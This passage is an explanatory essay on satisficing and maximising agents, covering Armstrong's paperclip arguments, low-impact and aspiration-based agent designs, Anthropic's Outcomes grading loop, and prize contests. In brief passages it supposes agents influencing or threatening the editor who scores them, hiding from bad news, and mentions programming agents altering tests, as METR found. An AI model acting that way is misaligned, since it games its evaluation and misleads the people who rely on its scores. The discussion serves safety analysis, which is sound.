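The example is correct for an agent that applies its target separately to each decision. If Sally chose a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepted this, and concluded that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter pointed out that such an agent still has a choice whenever several strategies reach the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could accept the 9 and have no reason to rewrite herself.

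Some commenters proposed counting paperclips beyond the ninth as worth nothing. A one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips satisfies Armstrong's agent because its expected value is ten, although it almost certainly produces nothing. Under the commenters' definition, the same gamble is worth practically zero. But an agent that maximises this capped value is never completely sure it has nine paperclips, which brings back Bostrom's problem.

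Requiring that expected utility never fall below the target again doesn't help either. Armstrong replied to one such suggestion that the agent could blind itself as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could reach it. In the newspaper's case, the agent would submit the essay and avoid reading the score.

### The best score by six o'clock

An agent that wants the best score by a deadline doesn't need to rewrite itself to become a maximiser, because it already is one until the deadline. Any improvement in its expected best score is worth something to it, including improvements that come from producing more drafts in the time available. How much it gains from speed depends on the distribution of scores. The next table uses the exponential scores again and compares this agent with agents that want the best chance of passing a bar:

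| Drafts by the deadline | Expected best score | Chance of passing a bar that 1 in 20 reaches | Chance of passing a bar that 1 in 100,000 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 64% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 5.9 | over 99.99% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 8.2 | almost 100% | 2% |

For the agent with the deadline, each tenfold increase in speed adds about 2.3 points to the expected best score. With the easy bar, the first increase removes nearly all the risk of failure and the second adds almost nothing. With the hard bar, each increase makes success about ten times as likely. That agent therefore has as much reason to acquire faster computers as the one with no bar. If scores can't go above 10, the gains from speed eventually run out for the agent with the deadline too. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, going from 20 drafts to 200 raises the expected best from 9.5 to 9.95.

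Influencing the judge works similarly. If the agent's best honest draft would score 8.2 but it could talk the editor into a 10, the deadline agent gains 1.8 points by doing so. An agent that only has to be 95% sure of an 8 has little reason to influence the editor if an honest plan already meets that standard. If no honest plan does, influencing the editor may be the only plan that passes.

The two goals also lead agents to treat risk differently. Suppose an agent must submit either a safe essay that will score 7.5 or a rewrite with a 10% chance of a 9 and a 90% chance of a 2. An agent that maximizes its chance of scoring at least 8 submits the rewrite, while one that maximizes its expected score submits the safe essay, because the rewrite averages only 2.7. If they can score the rewrite before choosing which version to submit, both agents try it.

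*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a similar switch in a model of how organisms learn by trial and error. The model values each action by its share of past trials multiplied by how far its reward is above or below the target. Between two actions with the same average reward, it favours the more familiar one when that average is above the target and the less familiar one when it is below. The model is about learning rather than planning, but it gives another way that missing a target can encourage risk.

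### Can a satisficer be defined so that it does little else?

Armstrong (2015) points out in *Defining a limited satisficer* that a target alone doesn't make an agent put in the least effort it can and leave the rest of the world alone, which is how many people picture a satisficer. He lists properties that such an agent ought to have. Its existence should make little difference to agents with other goals, and they should have little to gain from trading with it or changing its goal. It shouldn't make a large impact for a small gain, or give effective help to a maximiser of its own goal. This last property would rule out the self-rewriting in his earlier argument.

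A commenter suggested achieving some of this through the order of the search. The agent considers plans roughly from the least effort and harm to the most, and takes the first that passes. To adjust the light in a room, it would consider the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. Written as a formula, it looks for

$$\min_x n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \ge t$$

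where $u(x)$ is how well plan $x$ achieves the goal and $n(x)$ measures its effort and harm. In the table of plans for the library essay, an agent that needs an expected score of 8 would then submit the current draft. The safety now comes from $n$, and someone has to define it. If it counted effort but not harm, a quick threat to the editor might come before a day of research.

Another commenter objected that these proposals are optimisers with different stopping conditions, and may share their faults. If "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" both meet the stopping condition, the agent may take whichever plan it finds first. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem, and said it was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

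The objection holds for goals that set only a target, but a stopping condition can still matter a great deal. An agent that examines harmless plans first and stops at an acceptable one never reaches the dangerous ones. But this depends on the order of the search and on harmless plans being good enough.

Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposed a construction based on these ideas. One reader understood it as an agent that comes close to maximising its own goal while barely changing how well other goals can be expected to be met, and asked whether that was safe. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, aimed more generally to define "low impact" well enough that a powerful AI would not change the world much even when given a dangerous goal.

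Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers would perform much worse because the limit applies to all of an agent's planning, and that the added safety is therefore unlikely to justify the lost performance. The size of the loss depends on the target. If the best honest plan would score 9.5, settling for an 8 could lose up to 1.5 points, but the newspaper may not mind if readers wouldn't notice the difference.

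### Aiming for a range

Another proposal gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested a utility function equal to 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the upper limit. Armstrong replied that the agent was still maximising a utility function, only a bounded one.

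In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed an agent design that doesn't maximise any measure of success. The user chooses some quantities to track and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called the *aspiration set*. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. A newspaper could ask for at least a 90% chance of an essay that scores 8, and at most a 1% chance of a libel claim. Because these are separate requirements, the agent doesn't have to decide how many points of score would make up for a libel claim.

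With a single quantity and a single target value, the method works roughly like this:

1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest expected scores it could reach from each situation and after each action. Say that doing interviews would let it reach anything from 6 to 9, and its target is 7.5.
2. It does the interviews, because 7.5 is within that range.
3. It adjusts the target according to what happens. If the interviews go well, it can now reach 7 to 10, and if they go badly, 5 to 8. The old target was halfway up the range, so the new one is 8.5 after good interviews and 6.5 after bad ones.

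If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 7.5, so the agent doesn't have to take extreme measures after bad luck to get back to its original target. When an action can't reach the target, the agent can balance it with another. If it chooses an action aimed at 7 half the time and one aimed at 8 the other half, the average is also 7.5.

Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct, finite model of the world in which no situation repeats. The proof covers aspirations that set target ranges for several quantities at once. They also conjecture that the number of rounds needed to find the method's reference plans grows in proportion to the number of quantities, as it seemed to in their tests on small random environments.

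The proof guarantees only the average result. An agent with a target of 7.5 could meet it by producing a 10 half the time and a 5 the other half. The proof doesn't guarantee safety either, because a harmful plan can have an acceptable average. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions helps, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Quantilizers rely on the same argument, which fails if harmful actions are common among the adequate ones.

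They therefore suggest favouring safer actions within the freedom that a range leaves. One measure they propose is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given situation, whether on purpose or because of a fault. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people usually do. They advise making safer actions more likely rather than always taking the action that scores best, because maximising a flawed measure of safety could cause the problem they are trying to avoid. The proof that the agent meets its target doesn't depend on whether these measures make it safer.

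It makes more sense to limit what the agent uses and changes along the way, such as money, computing time or the number of people it contacts, than to cap the essay's score, because the newspaper has no reason to refuse a 9.5. The newspaper could add the same limits to the goal of getting the best score by six o'clock. The agent would still try to get the highest score it could within them, including by influencing the editor in any way the limits didn't cover.

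## How are bars and budgets combined in practice?

Few real systems use either rule alone. A company that sells an AI agent has to limit what each job costs, and its customers want the agent to stop once the work is good enough. Someone who offers a prize for a hard problem may want to reward progress even if nobody solves it.

### A bar with a limit on rounds

In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a feature called Outcomes to its service for running AI agents. The user describes the task and supplies a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the finished work has to meet. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop works like this:

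1. The agent does the work and saves its files.
2. A grader checks the files against each criterion. It has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it.
3. If the files meet the rubric, the work ends. If not, the grader explains what failed and the agent revises.
4. The loop stops after three rounds, or after whatever number the user chose, up to 20.

When the agent reaches the limit, it gets one final turn, with no more grading. Anthropic doesn't describe any step that compares versions or restores an earlier one. The user downloads the files in the output folder, which will normally be the latest version, even if an earlier one met more of the criteria. The limit prevents an endless loop, but a developer who wants the best version as a fallback has to save each version along with the grader's verdict.

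Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, asked an agent for a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. Their rubric defined what counted as covering each of seven topics. It also told the grader to open every cited page and look for the exact words quoted. They allowed five rounds, and the brief passed after three:

| Version | Topics covered | What the grader rejected |
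|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5 of 7 | No figure for the fees that power companies charge for peak use; a news article as the source for a charging company's loss |
| Revision 1 | 6 of 7 | A press release as the source for the loss |
| Revision 2 | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

The process took 13 minutes, and the version that passed still had a flaw. The rubric required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for the company's loss was just the heading of a financial table and did not mention the loss. The grader accepted it anyway, and the work ended with two rounds unused.

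Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric requires it to produce evidence. A grader that is too strict makes the user pay for an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with a bad version. They also suggest watching for runs that keep reaching the limit with the same complaint, because the agent probably can't act on the feedback and more rounds won't help.

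A high limit also gives a bad draft more chances to pass by luck, because a new grader checks the whole document each time. The bad draft from the earlier example had an 88% chance of passing within twenty tries, but would have only a 27% chance within the default three rounds.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports success rates up to 10 points higher with Outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. The announcement doesn't include whether both loops did the same amount of work, so some of the gain could come from extra working time, as did part of the gain from feedback in Alexander's experiment with data science projects.

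Spiral, a writing service made by the company Every, uses Outcomes but returns only drafts that clear the bar. Its rubric combines Every's editorial principles with the user's voice. When a user wants several drafts, several agents write in parallel. Because Spiral withholds drafts that fail, the user could get fewer than they asked for, or none.

Programming agents often work in a similar loop, with automatic tests to check the work. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or money. Tests usually give the same result on the same program, so resubmitting it unchanged doesn't help. But the agent can often read the tests and sometimes alter them, which makes possible the cheating that METR found.

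### Trying again and keeping the better result

A bar can also determine which tasks get a second attempt. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one this way in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, on a set of games that come without instructions. In their software, a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 plays every game first. If it scores below 80, Claude Fable 5 plays the same game, and the higher score counts.

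This rule never replaces a good result with a worse one, and it skips the second attempt when the first went well. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to score 60 or 90. Always making two attempts and keeping the higher score would average 82.5. Making the second attempt only after a 60 gives the same average with 1.5 attempts instead of 2. If some attempts could score 100, the rule could miss a higher score, because a game that scored 90 would not get a second attempt.

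Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a program he released in 2026, uses the best result so far as its bar. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and tests how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the result beats the bar, the agent keeps the change, and the new result becomes the bar. Otherwise, it undoes the change. The agent repeats this loop with new changes until a person stops it.

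Giving every experiment the same five minutes makes the results comparable, but it favours changes that help quickly over changes that would help in a longer run. A more general weakness is that a change can look better by luck. Suppose the agent tries 99 changes that make no difference, and the measured results vary by chance along a bell curve. It will still keep about four of the changes, and its best result will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Running each apparent improvement a second time before keeping it would catch many of these false improvements.

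### A bar that starts the final deadline

The Netflix Prize used a bar to decide when the last deadline would begin. In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It measured accuracy by the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2}$$

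Customers rated films from one to five stars. Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 on the ratings that would decide the prize, so a team needed 0.8572 or lower.

The first team to reach 10% didn't win immediately. Its entry started a last call of 30 days, during which every team could keep submitting, and the prize would go to the best entry at the end. These were the leading scores on the public leaderboard:

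| Date | Team | Improvement over Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | KorBell | 8.43% |
| Late 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 9.44% |
| 26 June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 10.05% |
| 26 July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 10.09% |
| 26 July 2009 | The Ensemble | 10.10% |

The Ensemble, a merger of rival teams, finished the last call at the top of the leaderboard but lost the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The leaderboard covered only half of the test ratings, and Netflix judged the prize on the other half, which it had kept hidden. On the hidden half, both teams had an error of 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement on Cinematch. Under the rules, a tie went to the earlier entry, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble.

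With a bar alone, the contest would have ended on 26 June, and nobody would have had a reason to go beyond 10%. The last call gave rivals a chance to respond, although it raised the best public score by only 0.05 points. Testing on hidden ratings protected Netflix from teams that had tuned their programs to the leaderboard. Both finalists did slightly worse on the hidden ratings than their public scores had suggested.

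The last call had no effect until someone reached the bar, which took almost three years. In the meantime, Netflix kept teams interested with yearly prizes of $50,000 for the best entry so far.

The bar was also a poor guide to what the company needed. In 2012, Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained that Netflix had adopted two methods from the first year's winner but not the final winning program, because the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work.

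### Prizes for passing and prizes for ranking

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning contests for AI systems, pays both for reaching a bar and for having the best entry at the deadline. Its 2026 contests used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3, the games that Zeng and colleagues used. The published rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, divided the money like this:

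| Reason for payment | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First to reach the bar | $150,000 for 85% | $700,000 for 100% |
| Best scores at the deadline | $275,000 among eight teams | $75,000 among five teams |
| Best published solutions at two earlier dates | – | $75,000 |
| Best write-up of a solution | $275,000 | – |

If nobody reaches a bar, its prize carries over to the next year, but the top teams still receive the ranked prizes. In 2025, when the bar for ARC-AGI-2 was also 85%, the best entry scored 24.0%. ARC Prize still paid the top five teams, including $5,000 for an entry that scored 6.5%. A contest with only a bar would have paid none of them, and would have given teams far from 85% little reason to enter.

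The 2026 ARC Prize contests ran from 25 March to 2 November, with results scheduled for 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The ranked prizes gave teams a reason to keep improving after 85%, as the last call did in the Netflix contest, but nobody had to wait for a first team to pass.

The four teams shared the $150,000, according to Faisal, although under the rules it was meant to go to the first eligible solution. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize, which the rules reserved for the best write-up.

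Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and the $700,000 remains unclaimed. The team had also come first in the June round of interim prizes, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). Teams had to publish their solutions to win an interim prize, so rivals could build on that work before the final deadline.

How hard a bar is to reach depends on the budget that comes with it. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard software. The 100% score was not achieved within the contest's limits. Contest entries have to run without internet access and within a limit on computation, so a team can't send the games to OpenAI's model.

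Like Netflix, ARC Prize in 2025 used one set of data for the public leaderboard and another for the final result. It also made teams share their solutions before they saw their final scores, so no team could decide what to publish based on whether it had won. In 2026, the two ARC Prize contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about twelve per team. With that many entries, some of the highest scores on any public leaderboard are bound to be partly luck.

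### Bars on some qualities, the best on another

The newspaper could set a minimum score of 7 for accuracy alone, then print the best-written essay that qualifies. It still wouldn't have to trade accuracy against style.

However, part of the budget goes to drafts that fail the bar. If one draft in five is accurate enough, ten drafts give the editor two to choose from on average, and there is an 11% chance that none qualifies. Extra bars rule out more drafts. If half of all drafts pass each of three independent bars, only one in eight passes all three.

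SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, applies this idea while a language model is still writing. It seeks the most helpful answer whose expected harmlessness reaches a bar, such as the −12 that the researchers found for one reward model. For each token, it does the following:

1. It takes the ten most likely next tokens.
2. It has a model complete the answer from each one, and uses reward models to estimate how helpful and how harmless the completed answers would be.
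3. It calculates how much weight harmlessness needs for the average answer to reach the bar.
4. It picks a token at random, with probabilities that depend on these estimates.

With one bar, the probability of choosing token $z$ is proportional to

$$\pi(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_1(z)+\lambda\,Q_2(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(z)$ is the model's ordinary probability for the token, $Q_1$ is the expected helpfulness of the finished answer, and $Q_2$ is its expected harmlessness. A larger $\beta$ keeps the output closer to what the model would normally write. The weight $\lambda$ is zero when the answers would reach the bar without it. Computing the exact weight for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

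Suppose two tokens are equally likely and $\beta$ is 1. The first leads to answers with helpfulness 1 and harmlessness −16, and the second to answers with helpfulness 0 and harmlessness −8. With no weight on harmlessness, the program picks the first token 73% of the time, and harmlessness averages −13.8, which is below the bar. A weight of 1/8 reduces the first token's probability to 50% and raises the average to exactly −12.

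Now suppose the harmlessness scores are −10 and −2. Both are above the bar, so the weight is zero and the program picks the more helpful token 73% of the time. Fixing the weight at 1/8 in advance would have cut that chance to 50% here too, losing helpfulness for a safety gain the bar didn't require.

The bar applies only to the average, so in the first case half of the answers are still moving toward −16. The newspaper's rule of discarding inaccurate drafts is stricter, because every essay the newspaper prints has to pass. An acceptable average may not be enough for risks such as libel or dangerous instructions, where one bad answer can do serious harm.

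The researchers tested SITAlign with language models of about 7 billion parameters on three pairs of qualities: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model. The researchers set each bar at the level where answers would win or tie half the comparisons on the second quality.

On the safety prompts, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD (multi-objective decoding), which maximises a weighted combination of the qualities. With a minimum bar for humour, the improvement in helpfulness was about 10%.

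MOD scored better on harmlessness in these tests, so part of SITAlign's advantage comes from trading harmlessness for helpfulness. A stronger test would reduce MOD's weight on harmlessness until it only just met the same bar. Still, users who know how much harmlessness they need can set that bar directly with SITAlign, whereas with MOD they would have to find a weight that produces it.

When the researchers raised the bar, the second quality improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports stopping at a threshold for that quality. But SITAlign still maximises the helpfulness score, limited only by $\beta$, so errors in the helpfulness judge can still skew its results. The researchers leave open whether their approach reduces overoptimisation.

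### One budget for many tasks

A newspaper that needs several essays can stop work on each one when it passes and spend the rest of its budget on the others. The fact-checking editor from earlier passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If half of the drafts about the library are good, but only a tenth of those about the tax dispute are, the editor passes 50% of library drafts and 18% of tax drafts.

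With five drafts for each topic, the newspaper gets a passing library essay 97% of the time and a passing tax essay 63% of the time. If it writes the library essay first, stops once a draft passes, and uses the leftover drafts for the tax essay, the chance of a passing tax essay rises to 79%. The total budget is still ten drafts, and the chance of a passing library essay is still 97%.

Iyengar's CodeContests simulation shows the same effect with measured success rates from real models. A budget of 1 buys one attempt by a small language model, and the simulation counts a problem as solved only if the program it submits is really correct:

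| Average budget per problem | Fixed plan | Stop at first pass, keep the savings | Stop at first pass, share the savings | Share the savings and choose again what to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 10.9% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

The savings were 5–25% of the budget. The last column is on average 0.56 percentage points above the fixed plan (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.80), which matched the best fixed plan anyone could have chosen with hindsight.

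About two-thirds of the gain came from stopping early and sharing the savings. The rest came from updating the plan after each failure by choosing the problem and model with the best estimated chance of a correct pass for the money. This extra step helped most with a budget of 16, but its average contribution across all four budgets was too small to distinguish from chance.

Updating the plan matters more when some tasks are hopeless, because a simple shared budget can use everything saved on other tasks on the hopeless ones. Suppose the newspaper thinks a topic is equally likely to be hopeless or to give each draft a 10% chance of passing. The first draft then has a 5% chance of passing. After ten failures, the topic is 74% likely to be hopeless, and the next draft has only a 2.6% chance of passing. The newspaper should then try another topic if one has a better chance.

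Sharing the budget also moves effort towards tasks where passing is weaker evidence that the work is good. In the newspaper example, 90% of passing library essays are good, but only half of passing tax essays are. Sharing the drafts therefore gets the newspaper equal numbers of additional good and bad tax essays.
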